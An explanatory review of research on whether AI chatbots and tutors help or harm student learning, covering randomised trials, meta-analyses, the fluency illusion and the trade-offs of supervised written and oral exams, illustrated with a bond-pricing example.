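Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with active-learning classes in undergraduate physics. Each student tried both, on different lessons, and learned more with the tutor. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which summarises the trial, notes that these were immediate gains. A good class is a much more demanding comparison than a textbook, but a test straight after one lesson is weak evidence of what students will remember in a month.

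*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors with human tutors. Students took a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and took a second test with new questions. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning that the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.25 SD. That margin is about as large as many of the effects in this literature, so either kind of tutor could still have a modest advantage.

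British pupils who revised for GCSE science with Medly, an AI tutoring platform, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). But 31% of the 929 pupils dropped out before the final test (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group). The true effect may be larger or smaller, depending on whether struggling or capable pupils were more likely to leave.

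Contractor and Reyes summarise two longer school trials. In Sierra Leone, maths classes that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks scored 0.26 SD higher than other classes. In Nigeria, students who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-led sessions gained 0.24 SD in English and 0.21 SD on the ordinary school exam. The 0.31 SD often quoted for this trial also counts digital skills that the sessions taught directly. The sessions took place after school, so extra teaching may explain some of the gain.

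In November 2026, Li, Bray and colleagues published the largest university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They recruited 55 classes, with about 7,200 students, in subjects such as statistics and optimisation. The instructors designed their own AI tools, and a lottery decided whether each class got them immediately or a term later. Some tools were coaches that answered questions with questions, and others generated practice exams or simulated clients for students to interview. Li and colleagues then compared how exam scores had changed from earlier terms in the two sets of classes, using difference-in-differences as in the Chinese study.

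The exams were mostly supervised and on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 SD when each student counted equally and by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally. The confidence interval for the class figure was 0.02 to 0.51.

This result mostly concerns a different question from the earlier negative results, though Li and colleagues say it contradicts them. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial measured what purpose-built tools add for students who already have ChatGPT. An instructor who spends weeks building a tool may also rethink the course, or design the tool around the kind of exam used in the course. The trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of tool worked, and some tools didn't work as intended. One instructor rewrote the prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

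### Why the results differ

Whether people get answers or hints explains some of the pattern. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, steering people towards explanations or active work raised their scores without the tool by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou et al., 2026) reports the largest of these gains, from a trial with 95 undergraduates. Students who followed a structured sequence of prompts averaged 18.9 points on the final test. Those who used the same assistant however they liked averaged 15.7, barely above the 15.4 averaged by students who had only the lecture slides. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes a larger trial with econometrics students at a Chilean university. Encouraging students to use a course assistant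 increased use but not marks. Later guidance on how to learn with it raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

The other two steering experiments found no benefit. At the Technical University of Munich, programming students learned no more from a tutor with safeguards than from ordinary ChatGPT, and neither group learned more than students working alone. At Nottingham, written advice led students learning Esperanto to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. A Berlin trial even suggests that delaying help may reduce learning. Economics students who could consult an AI tutor from the start gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13 SD, which could be due to chance. Withholding help is evidently not enough to improve learning, and a student who asks an open chatbot good questions can learn from it.

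Time matters as well. Learning can be written as

L = t × q

where t is the time a student spends and q is how much the student learns per minute. In the Middlebury trial t was fixed in practice, since both groups spent about 33 minutes. ChatGPT users put slightly less of that time into writing and more into reading and searching. In the Chinese county, adopters spent about 30% less time on homework. At that rate, learning per minute would have to rise by 43% just to keep L the same. A model that made students learn 20% more per minute would still leave them with only 84% of the learning (0.7 × 1.2). The Middlebury result is therefore compatible with a loss at home, and Contractor and Reyes say themselves that it doesn't imply wider use will raise learning. But saving time can't be the only problem, because the programmers saved hardly any and still learned less.

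Incentives also differed between the trials. Middlebury students knew a test was coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. Liu and colleagues' participants gained nothing by learning fractions. Most homework falls in between, since the exam matters but is months away.

Offering students a model may also affect their effort, even if they don't use it. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) reports on 5,831 active students in a free online coding course, some of whom were given access to GPT-4. Those given access were 4.3 percentage points less likely to take an optional exam, although only 14% of them had used the model by then. If the offer had discouraged only the students who used GPT-4, nearly a third of them would have had to skip the exam because of it, so it may have discouraged others too. Students who used GPT-4 did better in the exam, but they had chosen both to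 use it and to take the exam, so the model may not explain their higher scores.

Some designers conclude that students shouldn't control how much help they get. Knowledge at Wharton describes a three-month trial with more than 200 students learning chess. One version of the software chose when to give tips, and another also let students ask for them. "Skill alone doesn't ensure good self-regulation," said Hamsa Bastani, who also led the Turkish trial. She argued for building limits into the system.

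Most of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon, and early advantages can disappear. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), Akgun and Toker compared students who studied with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or none of these. The ChatGPT group scored 22 and 20 points higher than the group with none of these tools on the first two assessments. Three weeks later, the ChatGPT group averaged 41 and the group without tools averaged 46, a difference that could be due to chance. But the guided students in Li, Liu and Ye's trial kept their lead for weeks.

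None of these trials randomly assigned students an ordinary chatbot for a whole school year. Such a trial would most resemble the situation in the Chinese county, where the losses took about six months to build up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence between controlled studies, which can measure whether people acquire a skill but only on a small scale, and companies' usage data, which cover millions of people but don't show what any of them learned.

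### What the meta-analyses measured

Deng and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 69 experiments with ChatGPT in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, students who used it had better academic performance, higher motivation and lower mental effort. The better performance may not mean that students learned more, because some could use ChatGPT during the assessment. Cardoso-Silva points out that, by Deng and colleagues' own count, nine of the 51 studies behind the performance result allowed this, 33 did not specify whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

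Let U₁ be what students can do alone after practising with a model, U₀ what the comparison group can do alone, and A the boost from having the model during the test. If only the first group keeps the model, the measured difference is

(U₁ + A) − U₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + A

Only U₁ − U₀ is an effect on learning, and a large A can hide a negative effect. The data from Turkey show a gain of 48% in practice marks but a loss of 17% on the exam. In a trial with 69 young beginners in programming, which Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison, an AI code generator raised performance during training by 1.67 SD but made no detectable difference to scores on an unaided test straight afterwards.

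Here researchers make the same mistake as the tutor did with the bond paragraph. Yan and colleagues made this criticism in *Nature Reviews Psychology* in 2025, and experiments that measure both outcomes support it. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved students' essays more than help from a human expert did, but didn't improve their knowledge or their ability to apply it elsewhere. The confusion persists in OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). Its subtitle is "What students gain from ChatGPT and critical-thinking training", but the gain it reports from ChatGPT is in the quality of work that students produced with it.

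The criticism doesn't show that the true average is zero. Many of the 33 studies that gave no details may have used ordinary closed-book exams. Contractor and Reyes avoided this uncertainty by pooling 14 randomised trials that all tested students without AI. They found an average gain of 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), nearly twice the median of about 0.10 SD for educational interventions in randomised trials.

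The pooled average is still a poor guide to how using ordinary ChatGPT for homework affects learning. The pool mixes open chatbots with tutors and guided lessons. It also averages the different versions within each trial, so it combines the Turkish students who lost 0.19 SD and those who lost nothing into one result. Some of the largest gains come from small trials, including the one by Hou and colleagues and a study of 70 dental students. The pool leaves out the trials by Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Li, Liu and Ye, all of which found harm from a model that gave answers.

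Cardoso-Silva also objects that the unaided test in any of these trials may miss how well people are prepared to learn something new. In a study from the 1990s, neither ten-year-olds nor college students could produce an adequate plan for saving bald eagles. But when researchers asked what they would need to find out, the children asked how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and past threats. Practice with a model might improve this readiness without raising a test score. None of these trials measured it, and the programmers' weakness at debugging suggests that practice with a model could just as easily weaken it.

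## Why do students mistake a fluent answer for their own understanding?

Students often don't notice when they are learning little from practising with a model, which makes it harder for them to protect themselves. In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with the open chatbot did not think they had learned any less than their classmates, although their exam marks were 17% lower. One likely reason is the fluency illusion, in which people find an explanation easy to read and mistake that ease for the ability to produce or use it. Psychologists were studying this illusion long before ChatGPT, mostly with word lists, short passages and lectures.

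### From an easy read to an early stop

Suppose the finance student wants to learn about bonds this time and asks a model why their prices fall when interest rates rise. The student follows every sentence of the reply, finds it obvious, and moves on. When the tutor asks about the two-year and thirty-year bonds, the student is still stuck, despite having done nothing dishonest.

People can't directly measure how well they have learned something. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013), in *Self-Regulated Learning*, compare judging one's own learning to a speedometer, which measures a car's speed indirectly, from the turning of its wheels. Learners infer what they know from clues such as how familiar an answer seems and how easily it comes to mind. They also have beliefs about memory, but often fail to apply them when a vivid experience seems to contradict them.

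Ease of reading is a reasonable sign of understanding when it comes from knowing the subject, as when an accountant reads a balance sheet faster than a beginner. But material can also be easy to read for reasons unrelated to the reader's knowledge. In several experiments, people expected to remember words better when the type was larger or a picture accompanied the text, but their memory was no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, found that ease influences these predictions both through the feeling itself and through people's belief that easily seen words are easier to remember.

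A model's explanation of bonds is easy to read because the model has already chosen the vocabulary, put the steps in order and connected them. The student did none of that work but still feels able to follow it, and can mistake that feeling for knowing the subject. A good textbook can have the same effect, but it seldom answers the exact question a student has in mind, and it can't rewrite a hard paragraph until the student finds it easy.

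Bjork and colleagues describe a related error called foresight bias. Students can see the answer while studying but not during the test, and they don't allow enough for the difference. It seems obvious that the old bond must get cheaper when rates rise while the explanation is on the screen, but once it's gone, other ideas come to mind, such as that higher rates make bonds more attractive and so push their prices up.

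The illusion does harm when students act on it, because they often study a topic only until they think they know it well enough. In laboratory experiments, they tend to drop items when another attempt at recalling them would have helped. Students who use flashcards, however, say they keep going until they have recalled an answer three or more times. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers from AI weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their understanding, especially for novices.

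### The polished lecturer

In a well-known experiment on fluent teaching, published in 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues filmed the same instructor delivering the same script twice. In one video she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes, and in the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students rated her 4.2 out of 5 in the polished video and 1.5 in the halting one. The two groups later remembered about the same amount, but those who saw the polished version had predicted that they would remember about twice as much as they did, while those who saw the halting version had predicted their scores fairly accurately.

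Each video lasted only about a minute and contained ten simple ideas. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues therefore used a 22-minute lecture written for a real class in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*. The two versions had identical slides and animations and differed only in the instructor's voice. In the first of three experiments, students in both groups predicted a score of 62%, and they scored 66% after the fluent lecture and 65% after the hesitant one. The fluent lecture no longer made students overconfident, though they still preferred the fluent instructor. In the third experiment, which tested students a day later, those who based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident if the instructor had been fluent.

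Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, did find an overall rise in confidence, so the illusion is real but doesn't appear every time. Carpenter and colleagues had expected it to weaken when students have slides and other material to judge by. A chatbot's answer is closer to the one-minute video, since it is short and often gives students little besides the prose to judge by. This comparison is a guess, because none of the students in these studies used a chatbot.

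The typeface experiments resemble real studying even less. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) calls it unfounded to assume that such contrived effects harm students' study habits, and recommends research on realistic differences, such as how well lecturers speak. The lecture experiments also give no reason to make explanations worse. Students learned about as much from the polished instructor as from the halting one, so a clear explanation is harmful only if it leads them to stop studying too soon.

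### Rereading and recalling

A student who has just read an explanation can read it again, or put it away and try to reproduce it. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared these two methods with 180 undergraduates, who each learned a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. In a recall period, students wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. After the four periods, they rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

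| How students spent the four periods | Times they read the passage | Expected memory (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. Their confidence would have been justified on a test five minutes after they finished reading. Similarly, a student who has just read a model's explanation may be able to repeat it immediately but not in the exam.

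In *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) had students learn 40 Swahili words and their English meanings. Once students had recalled a word correctly, some kept being tested on it and others did not. By the end of the session, nearly everyone had recalled all 40 words, and every group expected to remember about half of them a week later. Students who had kept being tested on every word remembered about 80%, far more than they had predicted. Those who had stopped being tested on the words they knew remembered only 33% to 36%, well below their prediction, and continuing to study those words made almost no difference.

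*The Critical Importance of Retrieval* may have understated the benefit of rereading. *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning* replicated the result but, after controlling for the spacing between repetitions of each word, found that restudying also helped. Learning vocabulary is also very different from understanding bonds. Karpicke (2011) is more useful here because the students studied science texts. Those who practised recalling a text did better than those who drew diagrams of its concepts, including on questions that required inferences. They did better even when the final test was to draw such a diagram.

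Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down during practice but improve what they retain. Examples include self-testing, spacing out study sessions and mixing different kinds of problem. Students tend to misjudge these conditions even after trying them. In a series of experiments that Bjork and colleagues describe, 90% of students learned more when they spaced their practice than when they crammed, yet afterwards 72% said that cramming had worked better. Cramming feels easier, and people tend to mistake easier processing for better processing.

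In a survey of 472 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 90% said they tested themselves in some way. About 70% said they did it to find out how well they had learned the material, and only 18% because they learned more that way than by rereading. Checking what they have learned is also a good reason for students who rely on a language model to test themselves. If they try to explain bond prices from memory and fail, the failure corrects the impression of understanding they got from reading the model's explanation.

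*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students will give high ratings to AI tutors that remove useful struggle, because fluency feels like understanding. This is plausible, but the analytics students in Li, Liu and Ye's trial rated the guided version of ChatGPT higher, even though they used it less. They seem to have recognised what would help them and still preferred the quicker option, so warning them about the fluency illusion might not have changed much.

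Not every difficulty is desirable. The halting lecturer was harder to follow and taught students nothing extra. Answering a question about maturities makes a student think about bonds in a way that decoding a muddled explanation does not.

### What people believe after using a model

Few studies have measured both confidence and knowledge after people used a model, and their results conflict. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, on reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. In the first, help from a model raised scores by about three points compared with a normal baseline, but participants overestimated their own performance by about four points. Weak performers usually overrate themselves most. In a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, students in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile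 on average. With a model, this gap in overrating between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared, and people of all abilities tended to overrate themselves.

These participants were judging work they had done with the model. They may have trusted its answers too much without believing they could have found those answers alone. The experiments therefore show that participants misjudged their performance with the model, but leave open whether people also overrate what they have learned.

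*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) measured learning among twelve computer science students in Canada. Each student attended three sessions on algorithms, one with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, one with animated diagrams and one with a human tutor, and took a quiz without help after each. The students' confidence in their ability rose more with the chatbot than with the tutor, but they scored lowest on the quiz after using the chatbot and highest after working with the tutor.

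The fluency illusion would produce this result, but twelve students are too few to establish it. The tutor was also one of the researchers and had recorded the lecture that students watched before each exercise, so he knew unusually well what they needed to learn. Copilot ran on a GPT-4-class model, which newer models have surpassed. The animated diagrams raised confidence even more than the chatbot did, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to language models.

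The strongest evidence against a general illusion comes from the Middlebury trial, in which students with access to ChatGPT learned slightly more than the comparison group. Before the first test, Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. The average rating had risen during the session from 1.56 to 4.79 in the comparison group, and by almost the same amount in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the test, so if anything, its students had failed to notice that they had learned more.

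A week later, after the second test, the students estimated their scores and the effect of AI on them. Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing 37% to 38% when the true average was 51%. Students who had been allowed AI thought it had raised their score by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Students who had worked without it greatly overestimated its benefit, thinking it would have raised their score by 25.5 points.

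Several features of this trial may have protected students from the illusion. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and everyone had to produce an essay, which gave them some chance to discover what they didn't know. They also estimated the effect of AI just after an unaided test, when a false impression should be weakest. The averages could still hide a few overconfident students among those who had ChatGPT write for them. Students at home can read an explanation and close the window without having to write anything or take a test.

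### Brain scans and forgotten essays

The most widely reported study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), measured brain activity instead. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recruited 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers used EEG caps, which record electrical activity at the scalp, to estimate how strongly activity in different brain regions was connected. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group that used no tool.

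After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also tended to feel less ownership of their essays. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions, and those who switched from ChatGPT to writing without it showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised unaided.

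With 18 people in a group, and only nine making each swap, a few unusual participants could change the results. Kosmyna and colleagues also tested many connections between brain regions, which increases the risk of chance findings. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reporting. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* lists reduced neural activity among the risks of using models, but even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Someone who pastes in text is doing less writing than someone who composes it, and lower activity during an easier task is not evidence of lasting harm.

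The quoting result is simpler and probably more useful. People remember little of a text they didn't compose, which fits the research on recall. But the study didn't test understanding, and someone who can't quote an essay may still be able to explain its argument. The low sense of ownership is slight evidence against the fluency illusion, since people who feel that an essay isn't theirs have noticed that something is missing.

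### Epistemia

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, December 2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces judgment. A person in this condition feels they know something without having decided whether to believe it.

Part of their argument concerns how people find information. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the user has to open several, compare them and decide which to trust. A language model returns one confident answer that doesn't show where sources disagree. A student researching bonds might once have read on one page that rising rates cause bond prices to fall and on another that they cause yields to rise, and then had to work out that both are true. A model reconciles the two statements in its answer, so the student doesn't see that they appeared to conflict.

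Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model picks each next word according to learned probabilities and never checks whether the result is true. They also divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception through memory and reasoning to values, and compare each with a stage of the model's processing. They find a gap at every stage. For instance, the model splits text into pieces instead of perceiving a situation. They conclude that making models larger makes them more convincing without giving them more knowledge.

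Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think the comparison behind it is unfair, because it sets a person with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions against a bare model, without the retrieval systems that feed it documents or the people who read and check its output. Much of the gap follows from this choice. Human judgment is often poor too, and science is reliable largely because written records, replication and criticism expose people's mistakes. Astronomers can learn from a telescope that perceives nothing because they know how to check what it shows.

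Cabitza and Colombo also find the random walk too crude a picture, because the probability of each word depends on the whole context, which the model processes through many layers. They would ask which task a person has handed to the model, and who interprets and verifies the result. This is the better question for education. The student who read about bond prices had the model write the explanation and only read it, and nobody checked whether the student understood it.

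### Correct answers give less warning

Even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are wrong about models, and a model understands bonds as well as any professor of finance, the student is no better off. Students don't gain a professor's understanding just by reading a paragraph the professor wrote, and the same would be true of a paragraph from the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that Epistemia persists when a model's answers are accurate. The worry about learning therefore doesn't depend on whether the model understands, and better models won't remove it.

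They may make it harder to notice. An explanation that contradicts itself, or gives a number that can't be right, is a reason to stop and think. If a model gets a share *e* of its explanations wrong and a student notices a share *d* of those errors, the chance that the student notices at least one in *n* explanations is

1 − (1 − *ed*)ⁿ

if the errors are independent. The table applies this to 20 explanations, with invented error rates.

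| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Student notices half of the errors | 64% | 10% |
| Student notices a tenth of the errors | 18% | 2% |

Students who know the least about a subject most need to be warned about fluent answers. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that fluent output may be most persuasive when the learner knows too little to challenge it. It cites a study of beginning programmers in which stronger students could ignore an assistant's bad suggestions, but the suggestions led struggling students further astray. It recommends giving students practice with answers that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, and correct for the wrong reason.

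Errors were never a reliable warning, though, as the copying in the Turkish trial showed. A wrong explanation can also leave a student with a false belief, which may be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. An accurate model is still better to learn from, but its users need another way to notice what they don't understand. The finance student could close the explanation and try to work out which bond falls further. If the student can't do it on Tuesday evening, there is still time to learn the answer before the tutor asks.

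## Which forms of assessment can show what a student understands?

The tutor's question about the two bonds takes a minute to ask and is hard to answer without understanding the mechanism. A tutor with ten students can ask all of them, but a lecturer with 300 needs another method. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that European business schools are switching to oral defences and pen-and-paper tests. Both can be secure assessment, meaning that the conditions give good grounds to believe the work is the student's own. Other teachers collect drafts and version histories to see how students worked, or allow AI and mark students' judgment in using it.

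### Supervised written exams

Students in an exam hall can't use a language model, so their answers show what they can do unaided, at least on that day. Whether the answers also show understanding depends on the question. A student could answer the tutor's original question with a memorised paragraph, but not a question about a kind of bond the course never covered.

Supervising an assessment doesn't make the marking more reliable. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, review a century of evidence on how reliably people mark. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott had teachers mark identical exam papers, and the marks differed by dozens of points. More recently, 28 people who marked introductory programming assignments with a shared rubric barely agreed with each other or with their own earlier marks. A second marker can at least read the same written script as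 the first, without knowing who wrote it.

Critics also complain that exams favour recall and speed. A student who takes ten minutes to work out which bond falls further may understand bonds just as well as one who takes two, so a tight time limit makes scores differ for reasons unrelated to understanding. Better exam design can help with both. One teacher quoted in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* lets students bring unlimited paper notes and writes questions they can't answer directly from them. Setting fewer questions would reduce the advantage of writing fast.

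A two-hour exam can't replace a dissertation because it can't show whether a student would spend a month researching a company, notice that the first idea was wrong and start again. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) rejected closed-book exams for a course on AI products at New York University because open-ended questions about students' own projects don't suit a timed exam without materials.

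Rose Luckin, an emerita professor at University College London, objects that handwritten exams certify that students can work without tools they will use every day, but don't measure how well they use those tools (Pozniak, 2026, *What’s a good exam in the AI era?*). In the same article, Alex Scharaschkin of the English exam board AQA says that the less students know, the less they can safely hand over to AI, because they can't tell whether its answer is reasonable. If he is right, an exam without AI measures some, but not all, of what it takes to use AI well.

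### One question further

An oral examiner can respond to what a student says, whereas the questions on a printed exam are fixed in advance. Suppose two students both explain correctly why bond prices fall when interest rates rise, but one worked it out and the other memorised a language model's paragraph that morning. The examiner asks whether a two-year or a thirty-year bond would fall further, which a printed exam could also ask. The second student has an even chance of guessing right, so the examiner also asks why.

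In the invented class where models helped throughout, 54 students who understood bond pricing and 34 who didn't all handed in good essays. Suppose 48 of the 54 can name the right bond and explain the choice, and 17 of the other 34 guess the right bond but only 3 can give a sound reason.

| What the examiner has seen | Students who understand | Students who do not | Chance of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
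| A good essay | 54 | 34 | 61% |
| A good essay and the right bond | 48 | 17 | 74% |
| A good essay, the right bond and a sound reason | 48 | 3 | 94% |

On these figures, a minute of conversation gives better evidence than a good essay gave before language models, when the chance was 87%. Most of the improvement comes from asking for the reason.

By the afternoon, students who have finished will have told their friends about the two bonds. The examiner can then ask about two thirty-year bonds, one that pays 5 a year and one that pays nothing until the end. A student who has learned only that longer bonds fall further is stuck, because these last equally long. A student who understands discounting can work out that the second bond loses a larger share of its value, since all of its value lies in the most distant payment. (If the rate rises from 5% to 6%, it loses about 25%, against 14% for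 the other.)

Examiners also have to keep track of how much they help. If a student hesitates and the examiner asks who is stuck with the low payments for longer, the student can say "the thirty-year holder" without understanding anything. Challen and Zilles therefore give full credit only for knowledge that students offer unprompted or after a general prompt, and partial credit if the examiner had to ask about the specific point.

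One programming teacher in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* said that students who had written their own code answered questions about it within thirty seconds, while the others spent ten minutes searching through their submissions. But some students study a model's code so carefully that they can explain it without being able to write it. Participants therefore recommended asking students to change or extend the code on the spot. Being able to explain a model's code is enough if the course is meant to teach students to understand programs, but not if it is meant to teach them to write programs.

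### Marks for confident speech

Oral exams can also reward fluency over understanding. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, warns that first or last impressions can dominate, that liking or disliking a candidate can influence the mark, and that halo effects occur as they do with essays. In *Comparative Evaluation of Educational Methods in Surgical Resident Education*, Rowland-Morin and Coe (1995) commented on their earlier study of surgery students and accepted that communication skills are a factor in oral exams. They referred readers to a later study in which they had paid more attention to the content of the answers.

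Glenn Hurst of the University of York worries that oral exams may misjudge students who stammer, as roughly one in a hundred adults do. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) cites marking schemes that reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". A student who knows the answer may be physically unable to begin the sentence, and an examiner may take the silence for ignorance. Allowing 25% more time doesn't remove the block or the pressure. Hurst also opposes excusing these students from oral exams, because they would lose the chance to develop communication skills.

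Hurst would remove such phrases from marking schemes unless the course is meant to teach public speaking. This would cost nothing, but it probably wouldn't be enough. The trainee teachers marked down sound arguments because of bad spelling even though they had a separate scale for spelling. Hurst also suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions, but students working at home could have a model write both the script and the replies. A live typed conversation in a supervised room would be more secure and would let students who stammer answer follow-up questions without speaking.

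Students working in a second language can have similar trouble. One of Ipeirotis and Rizakos's students knew the material but sometimes struggled with "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". *A randomised controlled pilot trial of the influence of non-native English accents* (Kozato, Patel and Shikino, 2020) tested, in a small experiment, whether examiners also penalise an accent. Thirty-two trained British examiners marked videos in which an actor, speaking with or without an Indian accent, played a medical student questioning a patient about leg pain. The average checklist score was 41.6 both with and without the accent, though the accented videos received five fails and the others four.

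This suggests that any bias isn't large, but the researchers calculated that they needed 148 participants to detect even a moderate one reliably. The examiners also used a checklist of 21 specific items, which leaves less room for a general impression than a mark out of 100 does. Because the actor spoke from a script, the experiment couldn't measure the difficulty of finding words in a second language.

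Oral exams can also help students who write badly. The student who wrote "Bond pay same money always" might explain the idea well to an examiner who could ask what an unclear phrase meant. *Oral Versus Written Assessments* cites a 2024 study that linked interactive oral assessments to better academic results and fewer students dropping out. Switching from essays to oral exams will therefore disadvantage some students and help others.

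Practice should reduce part of the disadvantage. Wright and Ji (2026) interviewed academics at five British universities for *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* and heard that departments were adding oral exams without teaching students how to take them. "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it," said Marion Heron of the University of Surrey. At the London School of Economics, staff distinguish communication skills from understanding when they design oral exams. Wright and Ji support this distinction, but point out that students still have to speak well enough for the examiner to see what they understand.

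### How reliable are fifteen minutes?

The best evidence on the reliability of oral exams comes from medicine and related fields, which never stopped using them. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies and found that structured exams, in which examiners use set questions and a scoring guide, were more reliable than traditional ones. Agreement between examiners still ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Standard questions and examiner training raised agreement.

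Even in structured exams, students needed about six to ten cases or examiners before their overall scores reached a reliability of 0.80. Reliability here means how consistent the scores would be if students sat the exam again with different questions or examiners. If one case has a reliability of *r*, and the cases are comparable, *n* of them together have a reliability of

R = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

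Working backwards from 0.80 gives a reliability of only about 0.29 to 0.40 for a single case. Fifteen minutes might allow three short cases, which would raise it to 0.55 to 0.67. That could be enough to find students who can't explain their own essay, but it is too low to decide which of two students deserves a 62 and which a 65.

Asking more questions reduces only the errors that vary from one question to the next. If the same strict examiner asks them all, the mark still reflects that strictness, just as an average of ten essays still reflects steady help from a model. Challen and Zilles cite a study of the clinical exam for British physicians in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions. Medical schools often have students move through a series of stations with a different examiner at each, which reduces both the errors that vary between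 questions and the effect of any one examiner's strictness.

*Fairness as an Ethical Imperative in Dental Assessment* reports a survey of 368 German dental students, who strongly supported clear pass criteria and structured questions. In a separate survey at a conference of student representatives, 168 participants thought that examiners substantially influenced grades.

Examiners who stick closely to a script are less able to follow up an unexpected answer, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos's students complained that it was unfair for different people to get different questions. A finance department could prepare a set of bond comparisons of similar difficulty and let examiners choose among them. Trying the questions on students beforehand would help to check that they are equally hard.

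### Seventy-five hours

If each of 300 students has a 15-minute oral exam, one examiner needs 75 hours. Preparing the questions takes more time, as does moderation, in which colleagues check that examiners apply the same standard. The studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed give 25 to 37.5 hours for 150 students, or 10 to 15 minutes each. A computing course that Challen and Zilles cited took longer, at 20 hours for 40 students, or 30 minutes each.

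| Arrangement for 300 students | Examiner hours |
|---|---|
| Five minutes each, one examiner | 25 |
| Fifteen minutes each, one examiner | 75 |
| Fifteen minutes each plus five between students, one examiner | 100 |
| Thirty minutes each, one examiner | 150 |
| Fifteen minutes each plus five between students, two examiners | 200 |

Marking 300 written exam scripts at 15 minutes each also takes 75 hours. Teachers in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* say paper exams are painful to mark. University of Sussex guidance for staff lists marking in the moment as an advantage of oral exams. An oral exam marked this way may therefore take no more staff time than a written script.

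For the same 75 hours of staff time, however, a two-hour written exam collects eight times as much work from each student. Markers can also read scripts whenever they like, while an oral exam requires the student and examiner to be available at the same time. One examiner would need two full working weeks to hold all the orals. The examiner would get more tired, and later students would learn the questions from earlier ones.

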